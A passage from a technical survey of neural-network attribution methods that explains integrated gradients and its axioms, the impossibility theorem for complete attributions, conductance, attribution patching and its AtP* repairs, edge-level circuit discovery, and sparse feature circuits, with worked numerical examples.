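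Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the result within 5% of the integral. They used 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation system. Each step needs a forward and backward pass, so the method takes far more computation than a single gradient.

### The scores add up to the change in output

In the example, the score of the only input equalled the change in f. With several inputs, the scores sum to the change. To prove this, let g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)), the output at a point on the line. By the chain rule,

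g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′))

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0) on the left, which is F(x) − F(x′), and the sum of all the scores on the right. The scores therefore add up to the change in output, a property called completeness. This provides a useful check, because if the computed scores don't add up to the measured change, the numerical integral needs more steps.

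The 2017 paper states the result for any continuous function that is differentiable almost everywhere. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) reports that this is false in general, because the function may have no gradient at any point on the line. For example, max(x1, x2) has no gradient anywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The result holds if F is continuously differentiable, or if its slope is bounded and it has a gradient at almost every point of the line.

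### Choosing a method by its axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues chose axioms, properties that any good method should have, because they did not trust experiments to settle the matter. If deleting the highest-scoring pixels barely changes a prediction, the scores may be wrong, or the network may be reacting oddly to a damaged image. Their axioms for scores Aᵢ are:

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
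|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The scores add up to the change in output | Σᵢ Aᵢ = F(x) − F(x′) |
| Sensitivity | If only input i differs from the baseline and the output changes, i has a non-zero score | x and x′ differ only in i, F(x) ≠ F(x′) ⇒ Aᵢ ≠ 0 |
| Dummy | An input that never affects the output scores zero | F does not depend on xᵢ ⇒ Aᵢ = 0 |
| Linearity | The scores for a weighted sum of two networks are the weighted sum of their scores | A(aF + bG) = a·A(F) + b·A(G) |
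| Implementation invariance | Two networks that compute the same function have the same scores | F = G everywhere ⇒ A(F) = A(G) |
| Symmetry | Interchangeable inputs with equal values and equal baselines have equal scores | F(x1, x2) = F(x2, x1) always, x1 = x2, x′1 = x′2 ⇒ A1 = A2 |

Gradients and guided backpropagation violate sensitivity because of saturation. DeepLIFT avoids that problem by using a reference input, but it violates implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues use two networks to show this:

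F = relu(relu(x1) − 1 − relu(x2))

G = relu(relu(x1 − 1) − relu(x2))

F and G have the same output for every input. At (3, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients assigns 1.5 to x1 and −0.5 to x2 for both. DeepLIFT replaces the slope of each ReLU with the change in its output divided by the change in its input. It gives F the same scores as integrated gradients does, but gives G scores of 2 for x1 and −1 for x2.

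*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) explains that without implementation invariance, scores can reflect a network's architecture as well as the function it computes. This is a clear fault in a method for scoring inputs. Invariance is less clearly desirable when scoring internal components, because we want to study how the network implements its function. In practice, the axiom applies to these scores only through the part of the network after the chosen layer.

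A method can still satisfy completeness, dummy, linearity and implementation invariance using any path from baseline to input along which no coordinate reverses direction, or a weighted average over such paths. Economists had already proved this for the problem of dividing a shared cost. Among methods that use one path, only the straight line also satisfies symmetry. Another method switches the inputs from baseline to actual value one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the results. These averages are the Shapley values from game theory, on which the popular attribution method SHAP is based.

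Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree. For min(x1, x2) at (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0), x1 is the smaller input all along the line, so integrated gradients gives x1 the full score of 1 and x2 a score of 0. The Shapley values are 1/2 each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective. But the choice matters if we want to predict the effects of interventions. Setting either input alone to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0, and the integrated gradients score for x2 doesn't reflect this.

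Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, argue that the axioms are too restrictive. They prove that for smooth functions, any complete and linear method that also satisfies the dummy axiom equals gradient times the change from the baseline, plus a remainder. If small changes to the function can't change the scores too much, the size of the remainder is at most

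L · d · M / 2

where d is the number of inputs, M is the largest curvature of the function, and L measures how strongly the scores react to changes in the function. They suggest that known faults of gradient times input, such as copying edges from the image, may therefore carry over to all these methods.

This seems right for nearly linear functions, but the bound may not imply much for ReLU networks, whose slopes change only at kinks, where the curvature is undefined. Taimeskhanov and Garreau handle this by approximating the network with smoothed versions, but closer approximations have larger curvature at each kink, which weakens the bound. For f, gradient times input is 0 and the correct change in output is 1, so the remainder is the entire change.

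### The baseline is part of the question

Every score from integrated gradients is relative to a baseline. The small network from the first section, y = 2·relu(x1 + x2) − relu(x1 − x2), shows how much this matters. These are the scores at the input (2, 1) for three baselines:

| Baseline | Change in y | Score for x1 | Score for x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | +5 | 2 | 3 |
| (1, 2) | −1 | 1.5 | −2.5 |
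| (0, 1) | +3 | 3 | 0 |

With the zero baseline, the scores equal gradient times input, as they do in any ReLU network without biases, because scaling the input up from zero never switches a ReLU on or off. With the counterfactual input (1, 2) as the baseline, the second ReLU switches on halfway along the line, so the average gradients are 1.5 for x1 and 2.5 for x2. The score for x2 is negative because x2 falls from 2 to 1. With the baseline (0, 1), only x1 changes, and its score of 3 is exactly the effect of deleting it. Integrated gradients therefore predicts the effect of deleting one input perfectly if no other input changes along the path. Its errors about deletions come from changing all the inputs at once.

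Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and for which the network's score is near zero, such as a black image. A near-zero score isn't enough by itself. If the baseline were a photo of a microscope, altered imperceptibly so that the network's score for "elephant" is zero, the pixel scores would partly reflect the microscope. With a black baseline, however, black pixels always score zero, a problem that gradient times input also has. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues use embeddings of zero because, they argue, training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings.

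The strongest practical result in the 2017 paper is that the scores helped find a bug in a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a target. Several atoms had identical scores although they were bonded to different atoms. The researchers then found that the architecture did not fully combine the features of atoms with those of pairs of atoms, so the network could not tell these atoms apart. Someone could confirm this flaw by reading the code, which makes it better evidence for the method than a heatmap that looks plausible.

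For a language model, a counterfactual pair of prompts makes the choice of baseline less arbitrary. The line runs from the embeddings of one prompt to those of the other, and the scores divide up the difference between the two outputs. The points in between still don't correspond to any text, since no token has an embedding halfway between those of "John" and "Mary".

### Conductance and its shortcut

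We can score internal components by moving one layer's activations along a straight line and running only the later layers, but this requires a separate set of runs for each layer. It takes less computation to move the input along a straight line and record the activations and gradients at every layer, since the same m backward passes then cover the whole network. The internal activations rarely move in a straight line in this case, because they are nonlinear functions of the input.

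Conductance, which Dhamdhere and colleagues published in 2019, takes this into account. It multiplies the gradient at each step by how much the activation changed during that step:

Cⱼ = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂hⱼ) · (dhⱼ/dα) dα

where hⱼ is the activation of component j. Shrikumar and colleagues had pointed out in 2018, in response to an earlier version, that this amounts to integrated gradients on the hidden layer along a curved path. Conductance is complete: if everything passes through a layer, the scores of its components add up to the change in output.

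The common shortcut multiplies the average gradient by the total change in the activation. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, use it as their version of integrated gradients for components of language models. The two formulas agree when the activation changes at a constant rate, but otherwise they can differ. Suppose that h = relu(x − 1), y = 1 − relu(1 − h), and x moves from 0 to 3:

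| Part of the path | Change in h | Gradient of y with respect to h | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| x from 0 to 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x from 1 to 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x from 2 to 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Conductance adds up the products and gets 1, the amount y changes. The shortcut multiplies the total change in h, 2, by the average gradient, 2/3, and gets 1.33. The results differ because the average includes the gradient on the first part of the path, where h was not changing.

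But the shortcut has one advantage as an estimate of activation patching. If a component has the same activation on both prompts, patching it does nothing, and the shortcut always gives it a score of zero. Its conductance may not be zero, because its activation can rise and fall along the path while the gradient changes. So conductance is better for dividing up the change in output, but it's an open question which method better predicts the effect of patching. The benchmarks later on cover how these scores compare in practice and how many steps they need.

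If we only need scores averaged over many examples, we don't have to take many steps for each one. Expected gradients picks one random point on the line per example and multiplies the gradient there by the change in the component. The expected score is the same as with the full integral, because the point is chosen uniformly. The score for a single example can be far off. For f, one random point gives 0 or 2 with equal probability, when the right answer is 1. Averaged over 100 independent examples like this, the typical error is 0.1. This takes 100 backward passes, while 50 steps per example would take 5,000. If there are several suitable baselines, we can also pick one at random each time.

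### Apollo Research's case for the straight line

*Interpretability*, a post by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, makes the general argument for using the method inside networks. Apollo wanted to measure how strongly features in one layer influence features in the next. Besides completeness, dummy, linearity and implementation invariance, the post requires that the scores remain sensible when we describe the layer in different coordinates.

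A layer's activations form a vector, whose entries change if we rotate the axes. Suppose the baseline is zero and we rotate the axes until one points along the activation vector. Every other entry is then zero at both ends of the path. Apollo Research argues that these entries are inactive and can't have influenced anything, so the axis along the activation vector should get all the credit. On a straight path, the other entries stay at zero throughout. On any other path, at least one of them must move away from zero and come back, and for some functions that entry gets a non-zero score. The straight line is therefore the only path that satisfies the fifth requirement.

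This argument works well for the residual stream, where no set of axes is special. It's weaker for neurons, because a ReLU acts on each entry separately, which makes the original axes special.

The post describes two gaps in the method, which are how to choose the baseline and how to combine scores from many examples. A baseline of zero is simple, but it's unclear whether the biases should be zero as well. If the baseline is the average activation over a dataset, the scores no longer add up from layer to layer, because feeding one layer's average into the next does not usually produce the next layer's average. When combining examples, a plain average lets scores of +1 and −1 cancel, so Apollo Research uses the root mean square, which would be 1 in this case. This gives up completeness for the dataset as a whole, although completeness was a reason for choosing the method.

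In the comments on the post, a sceptic and an advocate disagree about completeness, though neither claims to be confident. The sceptic rejects it and sees no reason to care about the derivative at the baseline. The advocate replies that scores need some limit on their total to count as attributions.

They also disagree about computation. For a single pair of features, replacing one with its baseline takes only one forward pass, so it takes less computation than integrated gradients and is more direct. For all pairs between two layers with d features each, replacement takes d² forward passes, according to one reply, while integrated gradients with m steps takes d·m forward and backward passes. With 1,000 features and 50 steps, that is 1,000,000 passes for replacement and 50,000 forward and backward passes for integrated gradients. But the d² figure applies to measuring each pair's effect on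 the model's final loss. If we only want to know how features in one layer affect features in the next, one run with a feature removed shows its effect on all of them, so d runs are enough and integrated gradients saves no computation.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for complete and linear methods, a positive score doesn't imply that raising the input would raise the output, and a score of zero doesn't imply that the input doesn't matter, though people often read scores this way. Their definition of linear is narrower than the axiom above. It requires that if a model is a sum of functions of one input each, F(x) = F₁(x₁) + F₂(x₂) + …, the score of input j depends only on Fⱼ. Integrated gradients and SHAP both satisfy this condition.

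A single input is enough to see why the theorem holds. Compare these two functions at x = 1, with a baseline of 0:

a(x) = x

b(x) = 3x − 4·relu(x − 0.5)

Both functions are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so any complete method has to give x a score of 1 in both cases. But near x = 1, a has a slope of 1 and b has a slope of −1, so the gradient distinguishes the two functions even though their scores are the same. The full proof extends this construction. Linearity allows each single-input function in a sum to be scored separately, and completeness fixes each score by the function's values at the input and the baseline. The function can take any shape between those two points, so for any score and any behaviour near the input, there is a piecewise linear model that has both.

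The theorem applies to any test that uses the score to decide whether a model is rising or falling in some input. The probability that the test is correct on the rising model it handles worst, plus the same probability for the falling model it handles worst, is at most 1, which is what flipping a coin achieves. The theorem assumes that the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood we are asking about, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to contain the piecewise linear counterexamples. Sufficiently large ReLU networks satisfy the second condition.

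For a small enough neighbourhood, the plain gradient passes a similar test perfectly because it measures exactly what is being tested. Integrated gradients avoids saturation by including distant points, which makes it unreliable about nearby ones. For example, it gives a score of 1 for f at x = 2, although small changes to x there don't change the output.

A worst-case theorem doesn't show whether trained networks resemble the counterexamples, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, and checked whether the scores could be used to tell which direction raised the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Integrated gradients and SHAP did little better than guessing in almost every case. Raw gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of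 the tabular tasks, but on images every method was close to chance. The image test is harsh because it scored ten randomly chosen pixels individually, and people don't read saliency maps one pixel at a time. The tabular results are more troubling for integrated gradients, because users of those scores care about single features such as income.

The theorem covers only changes within a neighbourhood of the input. The baseline lies outside that neighbourhood, so the theorem does not apply to replacing an input with its baseline value, which is closer to activation patching than a small change is. Complete scores define a division of the change in output, and the theorem does not show that this division is wrong. In examples a and b, the score of 1 equals the effect of setting x to its baseline. With several inputs, a score need not equal the effect of replacing that input, as min(x1, x2) showed,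 but this is due to how the inputs interact and not to the theorem.

Later work mostly widens the problem. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, count an explanation as informative only if it narrows the set of possible models to a less complex set. By that standard, raw gradients are also uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, because the slope at one point rules out very little about a function that can bend arbitrarily nearby. Gradients become informative if we also know that the model's gradients and curvature are small. Günther and colleagues suggest reporting explanations that hold across a whole region. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that scores for individual inputs fail even on simple functions of one group of correlated inputs, and proposes scoring groups instead.

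Bilodeau and colleagues advise defining the task precisely and testing it by running the model, which can take a lot of computation. They estimate that detecting a 1% change in output with over 90% reliability would take about 20,000 runs for ten pixels of a watermark, even if the model's slope is known to be at most 1. Arora and colleagues instead train a score for each component so that the model keeps its behaviour when only the highest-scoring components keep their own activations. They argue that the theorem does not apply to their method because it uses only the order of the scores, not their sum, and optimises the task directly. This argument does not cover integrated gradients, but the two methods are related. Arora and colleagues prove that after a single step of plain gradient descent, their scores are on average those of integrated gradients, apart from a constant shift and a different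 weighting of the points on the path. Further training can then correct the scores.

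## Attribution patching: one backward pass for every internal component

Attribution patching estimates the results of activation patching for every component from one backward pass. It applies gradient times input inside the network, replacing the input with the change in a component's activation between two prompts. Nanda introduced it as a quick way to find components that may be important, before confirming them with activation patching.

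### A first-order estimate of a patch

Let F(a) be the output to be explained, such as a logit difference, when the model runs on the corrupted prompt with one component's activation set to a. The component's own activation on this prompt is a_corr, and its activation on the clean prompt is a_clean. Activation patching measures F(a_clean) − F(a_corr). The Taylor expansion of F around a_corr gives

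F(a_clean) − F(a_corr) = (a_clean − a_corr) · ∂F/∂a + higher-order terms

with the gradient taken at a_corr. Attribution patching keeps the first term and drops the rest. The score of a component is therefore the change in its activation multiplied by its intermediate gradient (for a vector, the dot product of the two). The dropped terms grow with the square of the change or faster, so the estimate should be better for small changes than for large ones.

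One backward pass is enough because every component's expansion starts from the same point. Setting an activation to the value it already has changes nothing, so at a_corr the patched model is just the model running on the corrupted prompt, whichever component we consider. The procedure is:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and store those activations too.
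3. Run a backward pass from the output of the corrupted run and store the gradient for every activation.
4. For each component, subtract the corrupted activation from the clean one, multiply by the gradient, and add up the products.

In the small network from the first section, changing the input from (2, 1) to (1, 2) leaves h1 unchanged and lowers h2 by 1. The gradients of the output with respect to h1 and h2 are 2 and −1, so the scores are 0 and 1. These match the effects of patching exactly, because the output is a weighted sum of h1 and h2.

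Attribution patching saves more computation over activation patching as the model grows. Nanda estimates that a standard transformer with N layers and vectors of M entries has N·M/64 heads, so patching each head at each of P positions takes N·M·P/64 forward passes. Doubling the model's depth and width quadruples that number, while attribution patching still takes the equivalent of about four forward passes. Checking the 100 highest-scoring components with real patches adds 100 more.

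The scores also add up within a layer. A head's score over the whole prompt is the sum of its scores at each position, and an attention layer's score is the sum of its heads' scores. But we can't add scores across layers, because part of an early head's effect may pass through a later head, and we would count that part twice.

The method also works in the other direction, using a gradient from the clean run to estimate the damage done by inserting corrupted activations. The two estimates use gradients at different points, so they can differ greatly in size even when the two patches have equal and opposite effects.

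### Where the estimate matched activation patching

Nanda compared the estimates with activation patching on the John and Mary sentences in GPT-2 Small. The two methods agreed well for the outputs of individual heads and for the heads' queries, keys, values and attention weights. They also agreed for the output of each attention layer and of every MLP block except the first. The scores recovered the broad outline of the known circuit for this task, the set of components and connections that produce the right name. The comparison covers one task on one small model, and Nanda presented it as scatter plots rather than numerical measures of error.

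The estimates were poor for the first MLP block and for the whole residual stream at a position. Nanda thinks the first MLP block in GPT-2 Small works largely as an extension of the token embeddings. There are only about 50,000 tokens, and training doesn't push the model to behave linearly between their embeddings.

For the residual stream, he puts much of the blame on layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each block reads it. Suppose that the stream has only two entries, that normalisation rescales it to length 1, and that the output is the first entry minus the second. The corrupted stream is (1, 0) and the clean one is (0, 1), so patching moves the output from 1 to −1, a change of −2. Lengthening or shortening a vector has no effect once it has been rescaled, so the gradient at (1, 0) is 0 for the first entry and −1 for the second. The estimate is

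(−1)·0 + 1·(−1) = −1

which is half the true change. The estimate includes the arrival of the clean information but misses the removal of the corrupted information. A single head's output is usually a small part of the stream and nearly at right angles to the rest, so the problem hardly arises there.

Nanda suggests treating the rescaling factor as a constant during the backward pass. In this example, the gradient becomes (1, −1), which gives the correct estimate of −2. This works well when the two streams have similar lengths and point in very different directions. But it tends to make the estimate worse for small patches, so it isn't a good default for heads or neurons.

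Gradients also miss components that matter only in combination. If the output is A·B and both A and B are 0 on the corrupted prompt, both gradients are 0, and patching either component alone also has no effect. Nanda argues that attribution patching mostly fails where activation patching also fails, and that the solution in such cases is to use a better prompt pair, or to patch the known component first and then compute gradients for the others.

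In one of his results, the less accurate score may be more useful. When a name-copying head in GPT-2 Small is disabled, other heads take over its role. These heads compensate over the full distance from corrupted to clean, so patching the original head can appear to do little. Partway along, the effects do not cancel, and the gradient often gives such heads a high score. This score is wrong as an estimate of the patch's effect, but it draws attention to heads that a search by patching could miss.

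Nanda also describes a version that needs only one prompt. It multiplies each attention weight by its gradient, which estimates the effect of setting that weight to zero. This quickly shows, for any text, which of a head's connections matter, but without a counterfactual prompt for comparison it also picks up everything that helps the model recognise English or expect a name.

### Saturated attention

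Nanda later advised a larger project that tested attribution patching on Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 410 million to 12 billion weights. The researchers worried mainly about false negatives, components with a low score but a large true effect. A false positive is easy to detect by patching that component, but finding a false negative might require patching every component. The researchers found two causes of false negatives and fixed both in a version called AtP*.

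One cause is the softmax that turns a head's attention scores into weights. With two keys whose scores are s1 and s2, the weight on the first is

w = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s1 − s2)))

and its slope with respect to s1 is w(1 − w). If the scores are 8 and 0, w is 0.9997 and the slope is 0.000335. Suppose a patch sets the first score to 0. The true weight falls to 0.50, so it changes by −0.50. The linear estimate is −8 · 0.000335, or about −0.003, which is too small by a factor of nearly 200. If moving all the attention from the second key to the first adds 6 to the logit difference, the patch lowers the logit difference by 3.0 and attribution patching predicts a fall of 0.016.

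In the opposite direction, the estimate is too large. When both scores are 0, the slope is 0.25, so the gradient estimate for raising the first score to 8 is a weight increase of 2. The weight actually rises by 0.50, and it can never exceed 1. This overestimate leads to one wasted patch, but the underestimate can hide one of the most important heads in the circuit.

AtP* fixes this by recomputing the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key, instead of treating the softmax as linear. It then multiplies the change in the attention weights by the gradient with respect to them. In the example, this gives −0.50 · 6 = −3.0, the correct result. The method still treats everything after the attention weights as linear.

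Recomputing the weights is simple for a query, which affects attention from only one position. A key affects attention from every later position, so a naive calculation for a prompt of T tokens takes an amount of work proportional to T³ for each head. A shortcut reduces this to T². When only one score changes, the remaining weights keep their proportions to one another, so the new weight depends only on the old weight and the change in score:

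new w = σ(log(w / (1 − w)) + change in score)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). In the example, the logarithm is 8 and the change is −8, so the new weight is σ(0) = 0.50. This repair does not alter the backward pass itself. Some other methods do so by replacing the gradient of the softmax, and a later section covers them.

### Direct and indirect effects that cancel

A component adds its output to the residual stream. This output can affect the final answer directly, and indirectly by changing what later layers compute. If these two effects have opposite signs, a small error in estimating one can remove most of the estimated total effect.

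Suppose that patching a head changes the logit difference by +5 directly and by −4 through a later layer, for a total of +1. If the gradient gives the correct direct effect but an indirect effect of −5, the estimated total is 0, so a 25% error in the indirect effect makes the head look irrelevant.

AtP* addresses this with a method called GradDrop. It runs one backward pass for each of the model's L layers, each time blocking the gradient that flows through one layer's output. It then takes the absolute value of each resulting score and averages:

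score = (1 / (L − 1)) · Σ_ℓ |(a_corr − a_clean) · ∂F/∂a with layer ℓ blocked|

The difference is taken in that order because the project inserted corrupted activations into the clean run. The divisor is L − 1 because blocking the component's own layer always gives zero.

If the model in the example has 12 layers, blocking a layer that plays no part leaves the estimate at 0, but blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect leaves the direct effect of 5. The average is 5/11, or about 0.45. This is still a poor estimate of the true effect of 1, but it moves the head up the list. For a head with only a direct effect of 5, the average is 5, the same as before.

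For a model with L layers, GradDrop takes L backward passes instead of one. Reusing intermediate results reduces this to (L + 1)/2, or 6.5 for a 12-layer model.

### How well the repairs worked

The Pythia experiments measured how many forward passes each method needed to find and confirm the components with the largest true effects. The researchers first estimated each component's effect, then patched components from the largest estimate down until they had confirmed the top K. A false negative therefore added many forward passes, because they had to patch many other components before reaching it. They tested individual neurons on prompts such as "City: Barcelona, Country:", paired with a prompt about Beijing, and attention components on sentences like the John and Mary ones.

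Plain attribution patching needed fewer passes than every alternative that did not use gradients. These alternatives included patching components in random order, patching random subsets and comparing the averages with and without each component, and patching large blocks and then dividing the best ones. AtP* did even better. GradDrop never increased the number of false negatives, and it clearly improved the ranking of the neurons that plain attribution patching had underestimated most. The gradient methods worked only slightly less well when the two prompts were unrelated text fragments rather than prompts that differed in one detail.

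The extra backward passes were not always worth it. Cancellation tends to occur on particular prompts, so averaging the absolute scores over many pairs reduces the problem. The researchers recommend the full AtP* for a single pair, but for many pairs they recommend only the attention repair for heads and plain attribution patching for neurons. They scored neurons after the nonlinear function, so that function's curvature does not add error to the approximation.

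The researchers evaluated the order of the scores but did not measure how close the estimated effects were to the true ones. Most of their experiments inserted corrupted activations into the clean run. When they instead inserted clean activations into the corrupted run, as Nanda had, AtP* performed noticeably worse on the name task, and they could not satisfactorily explain why. There is therefore less evidence to support using attribution patching to find components that restore an answer.

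Patching random subsets of components can also show how large an effect the ranking could have missed. If subsets that contain a low-ranked component have about the same average effect as subsets without it, the component is unlikely to have a large effect on its own. The researchers used this to calculate an upper bound, at a chosen level of confidence, on the largest effect outside the top 1,024 components. This takes more forward passes, but far fewer than patching every component.

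### From components to edges

A list of important heads doesn't show how they work together. To find that out, we need to score the edges between them. Patching an edge is a simple case of path patching, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes as changing the signal along a chosen path and leaving the rest of the network untouched. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 Small, with each head and each MLP block as one component.

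The gradients for all these edges come from the same backward pass. The input to a component v is the sum of the outputs of all earlier components, so a small change in what u sends to v has the same effect as an equal change in v's whole input. The score of the edge is therefore

score(u → v) = (change in u's output) · (gradient with respect to v's input)

Suppose u's output changes by (2, −1) and only two later components read it. If the gradients with respect to their inputs are (1, 0) and (0.5, 1), the first edge scores 2 and the second scores 1 − 1 = 0, so the whole effect of u passes through the first edge. The two scores add up to u's own score because the gradient with respect to u's output is the sum of the two gradients, (1.5, 1).

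Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, turned this formula, which Nanda had proposed, into an algorithm for finding circuits. Edge attribution patching scores every edge, averages the scores over many prompt pairs, and keeps the k edges with the largest absolute averages. The main alternative was ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery), which starts at the output and works backward, patching edges in turn and removing those that make little difference. ACDC needs a forward pass for every edge (*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, 2024). This implies that the number of passes grows at most with the square of the number of components, not exponentially as Syed and colleagues write, but that is still far more than the constant number edge attribution patching needs.

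They compared the two algorithms on three tasks whose circuits other researchers had already found, mostly by hand. The tasks were the name task, completing Python function documentation, and choosing a plausible final year for an event. For each k, they measured the share of the known circuit's edges that the algorithm recovered and the share of other edges that it wrongly included. Edge attribution patching had the best overall curve on two tasks. On the third, ACDC was better when it used the KL divergence, a measure of how far the output probabilities moved from the originals.

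This result is strange because a fast approximation to patching beat an algorithm that uses real patches, even though the approximation was inaccurate. On the documentation task, the estimated and true effects of edges were only weakly correlated (R² = 0.27), and Syed and colleagues conclude from the line of best fit that the estimates were about twice as large as the true effects. The worst outliers were edges from the embeddings. As an edge's activation moves from its clean to its corrupted value, the output changes quickly at first and then levels off or turns back, so the initial slope exaggerates the total change. Syed and colleagues suspect that a mixture of two embeddings is an abnormal input for the model.

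Part of the explanation may be that finding a circuit requires only a good selection of edges, not exact effect sizes. The test also measures agreement with circuits that people had found, which Syed and colleagues acknowledge are imperfect. When they ran ACDC on the edges that survived attribution patching, they got a better result on the documentation task than with attribution patching alone. They therefore advise using the gradient to narrow the candidates and real patches to make the final choice.

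Edge attribution patching can't use the KL divergence. The divergence is zero when nothing has changed and positive otherwise, so it is at its minimum on the unpatched run, where every gradient is zero. This is a serious limitation for behaviour with no obvious pair of right and wrong answers, since the KL divergence applies to any task.

### Averaging the gradient for edges

Hanna and colleagues combined edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, and call the result EAP-IG. It keeps the change in u's output but replaces the gradient at the clean prompt with an average over points between the two prompts:

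score(u → v) = (z′_u − z_u) · (1/m) · Σₖ₌₁..ₘ ∂L/∂(input of v) at e′ + (k/m)(e − e′)

Here z_u and z′_u are u's outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts, e and e′ are the prompts' token embeddings, and L is the quantity to be explained, with its sign reversed so that higher is worse. The method interpolates only the embeddings in a straight line and lets the model compute all later activations from them, which is the shortcut from the previous section. Hanna and colleagues found m = 5 sufficient, so scoring every edge takes five backward passes. The method also works with the KL divergence, because the gradient is not zero at the mixed inputs.

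Instead of comparing circuits with those of human researchers, they measured faithfulness. They ran GPT-2 Small on the clean prompts but gave every edge outside the circuit its corrupted activation. If the circuit contains everything the task needs, the model should still perform normally. They put the result on the same scale as activation patching scores, from 0 for the full model's performance on corrupted prompts to 1 for its performance on clean ones. They tested circuits of 30 to 2,000 edges on six tasks:

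| Task | Example | What the comparison found |
|---|---|---|
| Names | "John gave a bottle of milk to" | With the logit difference, both gradient methods levelled off near 0.6, while activation patching soon passed 0.8 |
| Gender bias | "The nurse said that" | Both gradient methods passed 0.8, but were slightly behind activation patching in circuits of up to 500 edges |
| Years | "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" | EAP-IG was ahead of the plain version by about 0.1 in small circuits |
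| Capitals | "Tirana, the capital of" | EAP-IG was ahead by at least 0.2 at every size |
| Verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | The plain version's circuits failed completely until they had 1,000 edges |
| Categories | "diamonds, and other" | With 2,000 edges, the plain version was only halfway to full faithfulness, while EAP-IG with the KL divergence reached it |

Plain edge attribution patching failed on verb agreement because it gave too low a score to the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP block. Its circuits also included many heads with no incoming edges, which receive nothing from the clean prompt. Once Hanna and colleagues removed the disconnected parts, the circuits of 100 and 200 edges were empty. One badly underestimated edge can therefore matter more than moderate errors in thousands of others.

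The averaged gradient estimates individual patches more accurately only by some measures. EAP-IG's scores correlated above 0.8 with real patching effects on every task, and the plain scores always correlated less. But the total error was similar, and over all edges the plain version's ranking was closer to the one from real patches. EAP-IG was better mainly among the top 50 or so edges. That seems to be enough, because most edges are irrelevant and their order doesn't matter.

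These experiments also weaken the earlier evidence from human-made circuits. Circuits from plain edge attribution patching share most of their components with the human-made ones, but some still fail to do the task. In a comparison across tasks, the circuits for capitals and categories shared 58% of the components found in either one. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on categories.

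A circuit can score well on faithfulness by leaving out components that work against the right answer. On the category task, EAP-IG with the KL divergence produced more faithful circuits than real patches did, and Hanna and colleagues warn that such omissions may be the reason. They chose edges by absolute score to reduce the risk, but had no direct test of whether a circuit was complete. A later section compares these methods on a common benchmark.

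### Sparse feature circuits

A faithful circuit of attention heads and MLP blocks may still explain little, because each component can have several unrelated functions. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2024) builds circuits from sparse autoencoder features instead.

Applying the attribution formula to features is simple. If an autoencoder writes an activation h as a sum of directions dᵢ with coefficients zᵢ, plus an error e that it fails to reconstruct, the score of h splits into

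Δh · g = Σᵢ Δzᵢ · (dᵢ · g) + Δe · g

where Δ is the change between prompts and g is the gradient with respect to h. For example, a feature whose coefficient rises from 0 to 4 and whose direction has a dot product of 0.5 with the gradient has a score of 2. The last term is the part of the effect that no feature accounts for. If it is large, a neat circuit of features may omit much of what the model does.

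The gradient saves less computation here than the size of the dictionary suggests. A feature that is inactive on both prompts has a score of zero and no effect when patched, so it doesn't need testing. In some successful autoencoders for a layer of 500 neurons, only 10 to 20 features are active at each token. But testing 30 features at each layer and position of a 12-layer model with a 20-token prompt still takes 7,200 patches per prompt pair, and scoring the connections between features would take many more.

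Hanna and colleagues describe the scoring method of Marks and colleagues as similar to EAP-IG, except that it interpolates each component's output instead of the embeddings. This requires separate runs for different layers, so the computation grows with the depth of the model. Hanna and colleagues found that the two methods performed about equally well.

Marks and colleagues used their circuits to edit a classifier. Suppose that nearly all the positive film reviews in a training set mention an Oscar. A classifier trained on them may rely on this word, and it will then make mistakes on reviews where the word and the verdict disagree. Their method, SHIFT, addresses such problems in three steps:

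1. Find the features that contribute to the classifier's output.
2. Have a person look at what each feature responds to and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.

In their experiment, this edit improved how well the classifier generalised. The person's judgement replaces training examples without the misleading cue, and such examples may be hard to obtain. The same edit would be difficult with neurons or heads, because removing one that responds to both the cue and the content of the review would impair the classifier's use of both.

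A successful edit is a stricter test than a plausible list of features, since the classifier's behaviour had to change as the person intended. But it tests the whole procedure and does not show how accurate each score was. SHIFT can work with rough scores as long as the misleading features are on the list, and a person can discard irrelevant entries. Marks and colleagues also ran the search without human supervision and found thousands of feature circuits for automatically identified behaviours.

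## Changing the rules of the backward pass

Gradient times input, integrated gradients and attribution patching all use the ordinary backward pass and differ in what they do with its results. Other methods change the backward pass by replacing the chain rule with a different rule at some operations. Guided backpropagation was an early attempt, and its maps barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's weights with random numbers. Later methods choose a separate rule for each operation, usually to correct a known error in the gradient at that operation.

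### Dividing up the output layer by layer

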